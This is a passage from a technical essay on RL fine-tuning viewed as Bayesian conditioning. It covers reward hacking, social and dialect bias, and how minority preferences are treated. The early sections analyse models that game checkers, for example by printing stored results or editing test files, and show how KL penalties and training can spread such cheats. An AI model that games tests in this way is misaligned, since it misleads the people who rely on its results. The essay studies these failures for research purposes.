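Sinha, Elango and Liu report in a conference poster a larger improvement from their own method on a task of the same name, from 418 molecules to 1,580 at the stricter threshold. But their REINVENT baseline found about a quarter as many molecules as GX-Chen and colleagues' baseline, so the two improvements are hard to compare.

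### Cheating under the ratio rule

The rule is less desirable when one of the equally rewarded answers is a cheat, because the cheat also keeps its odds relative to the honest solutions. This is why exploits in the coding task rise from 1% to 10% of outputs as β goes to 0. A tighter KL budget reduces exploits only by reducing honest solutions in the same proportion.

The model also has to move only ln 10, or 2.3 nats, in total, while Ziegler and colleagues allowed 6 or 10 nats for their story continuations. Those limits were for a different task, but they show that a developer could set a limit that looks cautious and that the model would never reach here.

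Now suppose the score includes a bonus for speed. Printing stored results is fast, so the exploit earns 1.5 while an honest solution still earns 1. At β = 0.2, the unnormalised weights are 0.09·e⁵ ≈ 13.4 for honest solutions, 0.01·e^7.5 ≈ 18.1 for exploits and 0.9 for failures. Exploits make up about 56% of outputs, and the divergence is about 2.8 nats. Exploits become more common than honest solutions once β falls below 0.5/log 9, or about 0.23. At β = 0.1 they make up 94% of outputs. As β approaches 0, their share approaches 100% and the divergence approaches 4.6 nats.

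The prior gives more protection when the reference model hardly ever cheats. If the model used the exploit once in a million attempts and the exploit earned a reward of 1.5, it would still appear in only about one output in 8,000 at β = 0.2. The posterior's safety therefore depends heavily on how often the reference model already cheats, and a developer may not know that frequency for exploits nobody has noticed yet.

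### Training that departs from the rule in both directions

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning merely passes on a pretrained model's cheating or makes it worse. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, use the ratio rule as a baseline for studying this. For a given prompt, let A be the set of answers that the checker accepts and H the wrong answers among them. Everything in A earns 1, so the posterior multiplies the probability of each of these answers by the same number, e^(1/β)/Z. If we add up the probabilities in H and in A and divide, that number cancels:

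π*(H)/π*(A) = π0(H)/π0(A).

The share of accepted answers that are wrong is therefore the same before and after, for every prompt and every positive β. Li and colleagues present this as a known result and call the share's average over prompts the "hack fraction".

The result holds for each prompt separately, but the share of hacks across all prompts can still rise. Suppose the model passes an easy prompt 80% of the time and 5% of those passes are hacks, while it passes a hard prompt 10% of the time and half of those passes are hacks. If it attempts both equally often, hacks make up 10% of its accepted answers. After perfect filtering, it passes both prompts every time, so the hard prompt supplies half of the accepted answers and hacks make up 27.5%. Anyone who looked only at the total would think that training had taught the model to cheat. Li and colleagues found a smaller increase of this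 kind, 5.7 percentage points, in their own setting.

Actual training also differs from the exact solution because all prompts share the model's parameters, so a change made for one prompt affects the others. To study this, Li and colleagues built a problem small enough that they could compute every probability. It had 64 multiplication questions with factors from 2 to 9, 100 possible two-digit answers and a transformer with about 100,000 parameters. In every version of the problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer for each question, so it made the same number of errors. The versions ranged from each question having its own wrong answer to all 64 sharing the same one.

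The hack fraction started at about 12.8%. After training without a KL penalty, it fell to 2.5% when each question had its own wrong answer, so training did better than the posterior would have. When all questions shared one wrong answer, it averaged 16.0%, but the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56% and their median was below the starting value. The results were clearer with a learning rate three times as large. The hack fraction for the shared answer rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points, while the separate wrong answers still became rarer.

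This happens because when an answer scores below the model's average on a question, training makes it less likely on that question and, through the shared parameters, on other questions too. If a wrong answer is rejected on 63 questions and accepted on one, the combined effect of the 63 can outweigh the effect of the one. If it is accepted on all 64, the effects reinforce one another. The size of each effect also depends on how often the model gives the wrong answer on that question.

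Li and colleagues checked this by training a separate copy of the transformer on each question, starting from the same parameters, so that no copy learned from any other question. The number of questions that accepted the same wrong answer then made almost no difference. Even when every question accepted the same wrong answer, the hack fraction fell by 9 points and the copies were right 95.9% of the time.

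The suppression is not dependable, since at the two largest learning rates training amplified even the wrong answers that only one question accepted. A KL penalty removes much of this uncertainty by pulling the model back towards the posterior, but it also removes the benefit. With separate wrong answers and β = 0.3, the hack fraction returned to its starting value and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. Some of that loss would occur even with a perfect checker, because the posterior at this temperature still gives rejected answers some probability.

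The experiment also bears on which errors in a checker are worth fixing. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that each eliminated 64 mistakes. One removed a single wrong answer that the checker accepted for every question, and the other removed 64 separate wrong answers. Fixing the shared error left the model 8 points more accurate at the smaller learning rate and 38 points more accurate at the larger one.

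It isn't clear how much of this carries over to large language models. The model was tiny, and the researchers had planted the wrong answers in its earlier training. They suggest that the mechanism might explain why other studies disagree. Zhang (2026) found that models trained with leaky test suites mostly repeated wrong programs that the starting model already wrote. The leaks differed from task to task. Khalifa and colleagues (2026) found that training amplified editing the test file, a cheat that works on every task. Nobody has yet measured the relevant quantities in either case.

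### The case for keeping the old odds

A defender of the posterior can say that it follows the evidence. If a checker would approve an exploit as readily as a correct program, its approval isn't evidence for one over the other, so Bayes' rule leaves their odds unchanged. A method that changed those odds would need some other reason. Changing them without one can increase cheating, as happened with MARA, which was meant to improve variety but tripled the cheating in the coding task.

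The same point has a precise form. The KL divergence splits into three parts:

KL(π‖π0) = KL for the choice between passing and failing + π(pass)·KL among passing answers + π(fail)·KL among failing answers.

With rewards of 0 and 1, expected reward depends only on how often the model passes. Changing the relative odds of passing answers increases the divergence from the pretrained model without raising expected reward, so the posterior keeps those odds the same. The posterior is therefore the smallest change that achieves a given pass rate. If it includes cheats, the fault is in the checker, which gives cheats the same reward as solutions.

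This is a good argument about inference, but it doesn't show that the result is desirable. The old odds reflect how often the pretrained model does each thing, which may have little to do with whether anyone wants it. The same is true of other traits that don't affect the reward, such as social bias. A model that never cheats would incur only a slightly larger penalty, but the reward doesn't favour honesty. In the coding task, a model that passes every time without cheating is 2.4 nats from the reference model, while the filtered model, which cheats one time in ten, is 2.3 nats away.

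Li and colleagues' experiment also makes it unclear what should count as "the evidence". If the checker rejects an answer on 63 questions and accepts it on one, a sensible person would suspect that the checker is wrong on that one. The posterior can't do this, because it updates each prompt using only that prompt's rewards. Training with shared parameters has a similar effect by accident, but it makes the opposite mistake when the checker is wrong on every question.

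Still, the defender is right that repairing the reward would do the most good. If a second check caught nine exploits in ten and gave them a reward of 0, exploits would fall from 10% to about 1.1% of the filtered model's outputs. At low temperatures, even a slightly higher reward for honest programs would make exploits rare. If every honest program received just 0.01 more than every exploit, samples from the posterior at β = 0.001 would include about 200,000 honest programs for each exploit.

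## Social biases the reward does not measure

Suppose a pretrained model writes short stories about doctors, and the doctor is a man in 80% of them. The model is then trained with a reward for good writing. If the reward does not depend on the doctor's gender, two stories that differ only in that respect earn the same reward, so their relative probability does not change. The doctor is therefore still a man in 80% of the posterior's stories at every β.

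The figure is invented but realistic. *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (Jiang, Keleg and colleagues, 2026) prompted four chat models 100 times for each of 39 British and American occupations and recorded the gender in each response. On average, the models were 25 to 36 percentage points away from an even split, so one gender typically made up 75% to 86% of the responses.

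For whole groups of stories, the posterior odds are

π*(man)/π*(woman) = [π0(man)/π0(woman)]·[E_man[exp(r/β)] / E_woman[exp(r/β)]],

where E_man is an average over the reference model's stories with a male doctor, and E_woman the same for a female doctor. The last bracket equals 1 if both groups earn the same spread of rewards. Leaving gender out of the scoring instructions does not guarantee this. If 60% of the stories about men pass a quality test but only 50% of those about women do, perhaps because the model has seen fewer good examples, the filtered model makes the doctor a man 83% of the time.

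Better labelling might not help. The bias lies in how often stories about male doctors appear, but the reward scores each story separately, so a labeller who reads one such story has no reason to mark it down. As with the exploits in the coding task, keeping the pretrained model's odds is sound inference, but nobody chose the 80% rate as a target.

### Prejudice against a dialect

The best-known measurement of a bias that survived human feedback concerns African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which people hear the same message in two dialects and judge the speakers. The researchers put tweets in African American English or Standardized American English into prompts that never mentioned race, such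 as "a person who says … tends to be", and measured the probability that language models gave to adjectives such as "lazy" and "intelligent" as the next word. One set contained 2,019 tweets with translations into the standard dialect, so the meaning was the same. Another contained 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect.

The study covered 12 models, the newest a June 2023 version of GPT-4. The adjectives that the models linked most strongly to African American English were more negative than any stereotypes about African Americans that experiments had recorded in people, even in the 1930s. In invented trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, the models convicted speakers of African American English 68.7% of the time and speakers of the standard dialect 62.1% of the time. When the crime was first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of African American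 English speakers and 22.8% of standard dialect speakers.

To see the effect of human feedback, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT3, which was trained without it, with GPT3.5, which was trained with it. They took the five adjectives most strongly linked to African Americans in each model and averaged people's ratings of them on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| Average rating of the top five adjectives | GPT3 | GPT3.5 |
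|---|---|---|
| Prompt names the racial group | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Prompt shows only the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

(The *Nature* article prints the first figure without its minus sign. The preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), has −0.221, which fits the test statistic in both versions.)

The stereotypes became much more positive when the prompt named the group, but hardly changed when it gave only the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues note that common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. Conditioning on such feedback would produce this pattern, because labellers mark down open insults, so the reward changes how often those appear but leaves associations that never affect a score unchanged.

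The evidence is only suggestive, because these models at best approximate a posterior. GPT3 and GPT3.5 may also differ in more than human feedback. The comparison used nine prompts, and the change of 0.12 in the dialect row has a standard error of about 0.2, so it could have missed a modest improvement or worsening. The test prompts also look little like a conversation with a chatbot, so training may never have rewarded anything close to them.

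### Tests on newer models

Comparing one model before and after training gives cleaner evidence. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, on Anthropic's dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers. One of their three methods was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model and whose exact solution is the same posterior.

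Unlike the older models, Llama 3 initially linked both very favourable and very unfavourable traits to African American English, and neutral ones to the standard dialect. All three methods largely preserved this pattern. With DPO and tweets of matching meaning, the link between African American English and each trait strengthened by about 19% on average, and by nearly the same amount for every trait, so the order of the traits barely changed. If the reward did not depend on these associations, an exact posterior would have left them unchanged. With unrelated tweets, the changes were less even. Associations with explicitly named racial groups changed more, as they had in the earlier comparison.

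The general result held when Barnhart and colleagues trained for three passes through the data, used other preference datasets, started from another model, Mistral, or had GPT-3.5 Turbo translate 74,806 training examples into African American English. However, limited resources meant they could adjust only a small set of added parameters, and more extensive training may have a larger effect. Llama 3 Instruct, which Meta had trained much more extensively, came closer to treating the dialects alike in one test, but it linked most traits, good and bad, to the standard dialect.

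The prejudice also appears in tests from 2026. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten models on judgements relevant to housing. All ten associated speakers of African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than speakers of standard American English. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) used rating scales and found a larger bias when a model compared two tweets directly than when it rated each alone. Neither result isolates the effect of human feedback, but both suggest that later training has not removed the problem.

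Some rewards also depend on dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reviews earlier work showing that filters remove much African American English from pretraining data, leaving it in 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major datasets, and that reward models often score text in the dialect lower. These findings concern the language a model writes more than how it judges speakers, but at a low temperature even a small penalty would make the dialect rare in the posterior's answers.

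### When annotators prefer familiar text

People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this tendency enters the data from which reward models learn. They use the reference model's log probability as a measure of how typical a text is, and write the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α·log π0(y),

plus a noise term that is the same for every answer to a prompt and so cancels. The number α measures how strongly annotators favour typical text of equal quality. Dividing by β and exponentiating turns α·log π0(y) into π0(y) to the power α/β. Multiplying by the prior then gives

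π*(y) ∝ π0(y)^(1+α/β)·exp(r_true(y)/β).

The posterior now counts the pretrained model's probabilities more than once. Suppose every story about a male doctor has a matching story about a female doctor that is equally good but a quarter as likely under the pretrained model. The odds of a male doctor are then 4 to 1 under the pretrained model and 4^(1 + α/β) to 1 under the posterior.

| α/β | Odds, man to woman | Share of stories with a male doctor |
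|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 1 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 2 | 64 to 1 | 98% |

With an indifferent reward, the temperature did not affect the doctor's gender, but here lowering β makes the bias worse. A perfect reward model would not help, because it would reproduce the annotators' preference exactly. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that collecting more preference data does not remove such effects.

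The power acts on individual texts, though, so it does not always increase the larger group's share. If the 80% consisted of eight different stories about men at 10% each, and the 20% were a single story about a woman, the male share would fall to 67% at α = β.

Zhang and colleagues estimated α from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated both correctness and overall helpfulness. The answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. *Verbalized Sampling* reports α = 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B to measure typicality and 0.65 using another pretrained model, GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when the difference in typicality between it and the other answer was one standard deviation above average rather than one below.

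These values cannot go straight into the formula, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. If two 200-token stories differ only in the doctor's gender, and the one with a male doctor is four times as likely, their average log probabilities per token differ by about 0.007. With α = 0.57, the male-doctor story therefore gets only 0.004 more reward. The size of the resulting shift depends almost entirely on the temperature, β. The share of male doctors would rise from 80% to 81% at β = 0.1, and to 99.5% at β = 0.001.

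It is also debatable how much of α is bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and a clear answer may be both more typical and more helpful. In another test on four preference datasets, pretrained models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs, but that would also happen if the models simply assigned higher probability to good answers. None of these tests covered gender or race, so although the evidence that annotators favour familiar phrasing is fairly good, it is an extrapolation to say that this leads them to favour male doctors.

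Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training. The user asks for five jokes with their probabilities instead of one joke. This raised the average score for diversity of meaning from 30.0 to 62.5 for jokes and from 11.4 to 21.9 for poems. Asking for five jokes without probabilities already reached 58.8, so the probabilities added little for jokes. For social bias, the more serious limit is that the method aims to recover the variety of the pretrained model. If it worked perfectly on the doctor stories, it would bring the 94% back down to the pretrained model's 80%.

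### Imposing a frequency

A developer who wants an even split can write it into the reward. Adding β·log 4 to the reward of every story about a woman doctor multiplies the weight of those stories by four, which cancels the original odds. If the writing reward doesn't depend on gender, this moves the posterior only 0.22 nats further from the reference model. The size of the bonus depends on the original odds and the temperature, so it corrects how often these stories appear rather than rating them as better.

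Generative distributional control lets the developer state the frequency and leaves the bonus to an algorithm. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, the source of the "Paris" experiment, define a feature φ(y) that equals 1 if, say, the doctor is a woman and 0 otherwise. They require its average to be 0.5 and look for the model closest to π0 in KL divergence that satisfies this. The solution is

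π(y) = π0(y)·exp(λφ(y)) / Z.

To find λ, the algorithm draws samples from the reference model, weights each by exp(λφ(y)), and adjusts λ until the weighted average of φ(y) reaches the target. For the doctor, λ is log 4. The resulting distribution has the same form as the posterior, with λφ in place of r/β, so conditioning on a reward can produce any split between the two groups. The method preserves the relative probabilities of the stories within each group.

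Khalifa and colleagues started with a version of GPT-2 that wrote biographies, only 7.4% of them about women, and trained it toward a target of 50%. After training, about 36% were about women. When they also required every biography to be about a scientist, 29% were about women and 75% were about scientists. The exact solution would have met both requirements, so these shortfalls came from training.

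*Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints* (Smith, Diamant and Trippe, 2025) describes more recent methods that handle larger models, with up to nine billion parameters, and more constraints, with hundreds applied at once. In its simulations, finding all the bonuses from samples in advance stopped working beyond about 30 constraints, while penalising the squared distance from the targets during training worked with up to a thousand.

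Jiang and colleagues add special tokens to the vocabulary, one for each gender. Their model draws a token with the desired probability and then writes a response that matches it. When the target was an even split, this cut the average deviation to between 5 and 10 percentage points. Ordinary supervised training on a balanced set of examples did about as well for even splits, but usually worse when the target was real employment statistics.

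DPO did much worse. It missed the even split by 50 points in all four models, so each model assigned only one gender to each occupation. Half of the training pairs favoured each gender, so the fitted rewards should have been equal and the exact solution should have kept the starting odds. Training missed the posterior, much as it did when a model asked to pick 1 or 2 ended up always picking the same number.

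### Choosing the number and noticing the bias

All of these repairs need someone to supply the right frequency. Jiang and colleagues use two targets, an even split and official employment statistics, which show that about 96% of workers in construction and extraction jobs in the United States are men. *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (2025) also trains models towards either equal or real-world shares. A model that simulates a labour market should probably use the statistics, while a publisher of children's books may want half of the builders to be women. The posterior does not determine which target is right, and the frequencies in web text may not match either one.

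The constraint also has to apply at the right level. If a model writes equal numbers of stories about doctors and nurses, and makes 80% of the doctors men and 80% of the nurses women, its characters are half men and half women overall. A single constraint on all characters would therefore leave both stereotypes untouched. But requiring an even split for every prompt would be wrong for a story about a nineteenth-century army surgeon.

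Dialect prejudice is harder to express this way. The complaint is that "lazy" is more probable after a tweet in one dialect than after the same tweet in another, so the constraint has to cover the model's answers to both versions together. A developer could use the word's frequency after the standard version as the target for both, but would first need the same texts in both dialects. Barnhart and colleagues doubt that the approach extends easily to other groups, because few differ in language in ways that show so clearly in writing.

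People also have to notice a bias before they can constrain it. When Hofmann and colleagues published their work, developers commonly tested models for open racism but not for covert racism, so they could easily have mistaken a falling score on the usual tests for success. Abdullah and Orji included two Nigerian varieties of English because earlier work on covert prejudice had left them out. Of the four varieties they tested, Nigerian Pidgin received the harshest judgements overall.

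## When people disagree: how the posterior treats a minority preference

In the doctor stories, the reward ignored the trait whose frequency was distorted. The posterior can also distort the preferences that the reward is built to measure. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that this happens whenever people disagree, even if the reward model describes their disagreement perfectly.

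Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the log odds of people preferring one answer to another equal the difference between the two answers' rewards. Suppose a user asks for a drink suggestion, and 60% of people prefer "coffee" to "tea". The reward r for coffee is then higher by log(60/40), or about 0.41, and the ratio of exp(r) for coffee to exp(r) for tea is 60 to 40. Xiao and colleagues extend this to any number of answers by assuming that the share of people who would pick y from the whole list is exp(r(y)) divided by the sum of exp(r) over the list. They call a model "preference matching" if it gives each answer with exactly this probability.

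### A 60 to 40 split

By the ratio rule, the posterior's odds between coffee and tea are

π*(coffee)/π*(tea) = [π0(coffee)/π0(tea)]·(60/40)^(1/β).

| Coffee's share under the reference model | β | Coffee's share under the posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 60% |
| 50% | 0.1 | 98% |
| 10% | 1 | 14% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 87% |
| 1% | 1 | 1.5% |

The reward is correct in every row, but only the first row reproduces the split. A low temperature exaggerates the majority, while a lopsided reference model can turn it into a minority. The posterior matches people's preferences whatever the split only if β = 1 and the reference model is uniform over the answers. Other combinations can match a particular split by coincidence. At β = 0.5, a reference model that gives coffee 40% also leads to 60%, but an 80–20 split would need a different reference share at the same temperature.

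Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form of this bias preference collapse, in which one answer takes nearly all the probability and almost none is left for the answer other people preferred. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) uses the same term for what happens with no KL penalty. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive the same power law and put typical temperatures between 0.01 and 0.1. At β = 0.1, with a reference model that gives both answers equal probability, an 80 to 20 split in preferences becomes a 99.9999 to 0.0001 split in the model's probabilities.

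The posterior isn't always more concentrated than the population. If the reference model gives coffee 40% and β = 1, the reward and the reference model's preference cancel, and the posterior is an even split. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* makes the general point that whether the posterior is more or less concentrated than the population depends on the reward, the reference model and the human distribution, and that the mismatch can remain even with unlimited data.

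Xiao and colleagues examined how lopsided real reference models are by drawing two random responses to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two open models from Meta, and comparing the responses' probabilities. One response usually had almost all of the pair's probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. This is weaker evidence about opinions than it looks, because each added token lowers a text's probability. A long and a short response can therefore differ enormously in probability while recommending the same drink. Xiao and colleagues suspect that length explains much of the effect.

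### Deriving a regulariser that keeps the split

Xiao and colleagues looked for a replacement for the KL penalty that would make the exact optimum preference matching. Let there be k answers with rewards r₁ to r_k, and let the model give them probabilities π₁ to π_k. Add an unknown function R of each answer's probability to its reward, and maximise

Σ πᵢ·(rᵢ + R(πᵢ)), with the probabilities summing to one.

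At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't help, so the derivative with respect to πᵢ must be the same constant c for every answer:

rᵢ + R(πᵢ) + πᵢ·R′(πᵢ) = c.

The desired solution is πᵢ = exp(rᵢ)/S, where S is the sum of all the exponentials. Taking logarithms gives rᵢ = log πᵢ + log S. Putting this into the condition removes the reward:

R(π) + π·R′(π) = −log π + constant.

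The left side is the derivative of π·R(π). Integrating both sides and dividing by π gives

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

Neither constant affects the optimum. C₁ adds the same amount to every model's score, and C₂/π adds kC₂ in total when weighted by π and summed over the k answers. That leaves −log π, whose average is the entropy.

This shows that no other form of R could work. This form does work, by the same argument as for the ordinary posterior, because the objective equals −KL(π‖π*) + log S, where π* is now the matching distribution. In the drinks example, if tea's reward is 0, a model that answers coffee 60% of the time scores about 0.92, an even split scores 0.90, and always answering coffee scores 0.41. Always answering coffee gives the highest expected reward, but the loss of entropy outweighs the gain.

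Xiao and colleagues also show that replacing KL with another f-divergence (the family that includes KL) doesn't remove the bias, because the reference model's odds still multiply the result.

### Getting it to write sentences

The new objective is the old one with β = 1 and a uniform reference model, so like any uniform prior over strings, it gives gibberish the same prior probability as fluent text. OPT-1.3B trained this way had a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 under the ordinary KL penalty. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step. The gap was smaller for Llama-2-7B, at 7.15 compared with 5.48, but that model answered one prompt by repeating the word "thank" hundreds of times.

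Xiao and colleagues therefore proposed a conditional version. If the reference model gives an answer at least a threshold probability, the regulariser is −log π, as before. Below the threshold, it is the ordinary KL term, −log(π/π0). The optimum is proportional to exp(r) above the threshold and to π0·exp(r) below it, so answers above the threshold stay in the right proportions to one another and improbable answers stay improbable.

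The experiments used thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. At most three complete answers to a prompt can each have a probability of 0.3, and a long answer almost never does, so the code presumably applies the threshold to single tokens. If so, every unlikely token still multiplies an answer's weight by the reference model's probability for that token, and the match is exact only between answers made entirely of likely tokens.

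Both models learned from a public dataset with 112,000 training examples of preferences about helpful and harmless replies. Xiao and colleagues measured success by taking two responses to each test prompt and computing the KL divergence of the trained model's odds between them from the reward model's. They highlight two comparisons:

| | Divergence from the reward model's preferences | Average length | Perplexity | Entropy |
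|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, β = 1, KL penalty | 2.23 | 108 | 4.82 | 1.05 |
| Llama-2-7B, β = 1, matching (threshold 0.3) | 1.57 | 254 | 5.64 | 0.79 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1, KL penalty | 1.16 | 110 | 6.81 | 1.85 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1, matching (threshold 0.5) | 0.68 | 229 | 7.08 | 1.71 |

The divergence fell by 29% and 41%, with reductions at every temperature and threshold tested, but a large gap remains. As side effects, responses became more than twice as long and their entropy fell, even though the regulariser is meant to reward entropy.

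The results are also measured against the reward model, so they don't directly measure how well the models match people. For the OPT result, Xiao and colleagues altered the reward model's original split by dividing the learned reward by β before computing the preferences to be matched, reasoning that learned rewards are imperfect and β can recalibrate them. At β = 0.1, this turns a learned split of 60 to 40 into a target of 98 to 2, which is the distortion the method was meant to prevent. At β = 1, where the target is the learned split, the best improvement for OPT was 24%.

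Slocum and colleagues keep more of the reference model. They weight the two parts of the KL penalty separately, with η on entropy and β on closeness to the reference model. With two possible answers, the optimal probability of each is proportional to π0^(β/η)·p^(1/η), where p is the share of people who prefer that answer. Setting η = 1 leaves the preference shares undistorted, and a small β reduces the reference model's influence. In the drinks example, with η = 1, β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives coffee 10%, coffee gets 55%, compared with 14% in the table above.

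In Slocum and colleagues' experiments with Mistral-7B, more entropy gave more varied answers and better-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions, but the models did best somewhere between the ordinary penalty and full proportionality. The researchers suggest that some of the disagreement in the data is random error, in which case favouring the majority works like taking a vote.

### Votes about facts and votes about tastes

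The main difficulty with preference matching as an ideal is that it reproduces labellers' mistakes. If 60% of labellers pick the right solution to a problem and 40% pick a wrong one, a model that matches them is wrong 40% of the time. If the reference model gives both solutions equal probability and β = 0.1, the posterior is wrong less than 2% of the time.

The posterior has a Bayesian justification in this case. Suppose each labeller independently picks the right answer with probability 60%. One vote for an answer multiplies the odds that it is right by 60/40, or 1.5. If an answer has ten more votes than its rival, the odds are multiplied by 1.5¹⁰, the same factor that the posterior applies at β = 0.1. A low temperature thus treats a split as many noisy readings of one fact. The inference fails if the labellers share a misconception. When 60% of them believe the wrong answer, the posterior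 is wrong 98% of the time and the matching model 60%.

The results on mathematics fit this. Slocum and colleagues found that ordinary DPO, whose target is the posterior, did best on easy and medium problems. Their more varied models beat DPO only on hard problems, and only when allowed many attempts. With 128 attempts, the varied models beat DPO by 10% on the hard part of a set of school mathematics problems.

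No fact settles whether coffee is better than tea. Polling more people gives a more precise estimate of the share who prefer coffee, but it doesn't make the tea drinkers mistaken. Xiao and colleagues therefore ask for matching only on prompts where no single answer is correct and the response depends on opinion or taste. Their regulariser can't separate those prompts from the rest, so someone would have to sort them. Many prompts also mix fact and opinion. A question about raising the minimum wage, for example, involves both forecasts and values.

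Even on matters of taste, matching is a poor way to serve one person. Suppose the user comes from the same population and the model can't tell which drink they like. Always suggesting coffee pleases 60% of users, while suggesting coffee 60% of the time and tea 40% pleases 0.6·0.6 + 0.4·0.4, or 52%. Asking the user would do better than either.

The case for matching is stronger when users need to know the shares themselves. Xiao and colleagues imagine a restaurant chain that is choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish and needs to know whether its customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. Social scientists who use language models to simulate survey respondents also need accurate shares. Slocum and colleagues raise a separate concern, that a single model which advises millions of people and nearly always gives the majority's view on a contested question may strengthen that view at the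 minority's expense.

A random draw is still a poor way to convey disagreement, because a user who receives the minority's answer can't know that it is the minority's. The model could state the split instead. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) compared these options in 120 settings. Models captured disagreement better when they wrote down the distribution of opinions than when the researchers sampled many answers and counted them. Sampling was better for predicting the majority's choice.

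*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, separates three aims that researchers often treat as one: covering the range of views that people hold, following a perspective that the user specifies, and reproducing the share of people who hold each view. Preference matching serves only the third. For contested values, covering the range of views in one answer often seems the most useful, but models don't cover them evenly. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), models summarised large collections of opinions from people in the United States on topics including tariffs. Every model represented minority opinions less well than other opinions.

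### Shares that comparisons can't reveal

With two answers, pairwise votes directly give the share of people who like each one best, but with three or more answers they may not. Suppose half the population ranks coffee first, then tea, then juice, and the other half has the reverse order. Every pairwise vote is a tie, so the Bradley-Terry rewards are equal and preference matching gives each drink a third, even though nobody's first choice is tea. If half the population instead ranked tea first, then coffee, then juice, and the other half had the reverse order, the pairwise votes would be identical, but nobody's first choice would be coffee. The extra assumption that Xiao and colleagues make about longer lists rules out both populations, but real people's preferences may not satisfy it.

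*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that perfect proportionality is generally unattainable from pairwise comparisons, and instead uses an upper bound on each option's share of first choices. Everyone who ranks an option first votes for it in every comparison, so its share of first choices can't exceed its lowest vote share in any comparison. The method gives each option a probability proportional to that bound. With only two options, this reproduces a 60 to 40 split exactly.

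One test compared the proportional method with standard reward maximisation, using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Reward maximisation recommended films that beat a randomly chosen one in 78% of comparisons, but it gave some people's favourites no probability. The proportional method won only 60% of comparisons, but it gave every film at least 49% of the share that its supporters would justify. The guarantee was much weaker in a language model test with ten colours and 1,000 simulated people, where the worst-treated colour got 9% of its due share.

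The loss in win rate follows from the aim of giving each group its share. Many voting theorists hold that an option which beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote should always win. Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can satisfy this principle and also guarantee every group some fixed fraction of its share. A 51 to 49 split shows the conflict, because the principle gives the 49% nothing. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that train a model to win such votes against any rival model. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these methods always settle on the single most popular answer. Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth change to the payoffs can guarantee preference matching instead, and they say nobody yet knows how to define preference matching when the Bradley-Terry model fails.

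A third principle is to protect whichever group is worst off, as *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proposes. If the coffee and tea drinkers each care only about how often they get their own drink, this leads to an even split, whether the tea drinkers are 40% of the population or 4%.

Developers can avoid the limits of pairwise data by collecting the share of people who give each answer. Jo (2026, *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*) trained a one-billion-parameter model directly on these shares from a large set of American opinion surveys. The trained model's average distance from the true shares was 0.13 on questions left out of training, compared with 0.22 for the original model across the whole dataset. The side effects were hard to predict. For example, a version trained to match answers from a television quiz show lost some of its ability to write creatively.

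Whichever method they use, developers have to specify whose distribution of opinions the model should match. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size. One prefers option A by 80 to 20, and the other prefers option B by the same margin. A model that assigns each group the other's opinions matches the population's 50-50 split perfectly but is badly wrong about both groups. Matching each group separately would expose the error. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) trains models this way, but warns that doing so risks treating people's opinions as a product of their demographic group, and that others could use such models for targeted misinformation.

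## Harmful behaviour that stays possible after conditioning

Some of a model's answers should favour tea because some people prefer it, but none should threaten users. A developer who could remove threats completely would do so, but conditioning a pretrained model on a reward can only make them very rare.

Suppose harmful answers to a prompt have a share ε of the reference model's probability, good answers have the rest, and every harmful answer scores Δ below every good one. The ratio rule then gives

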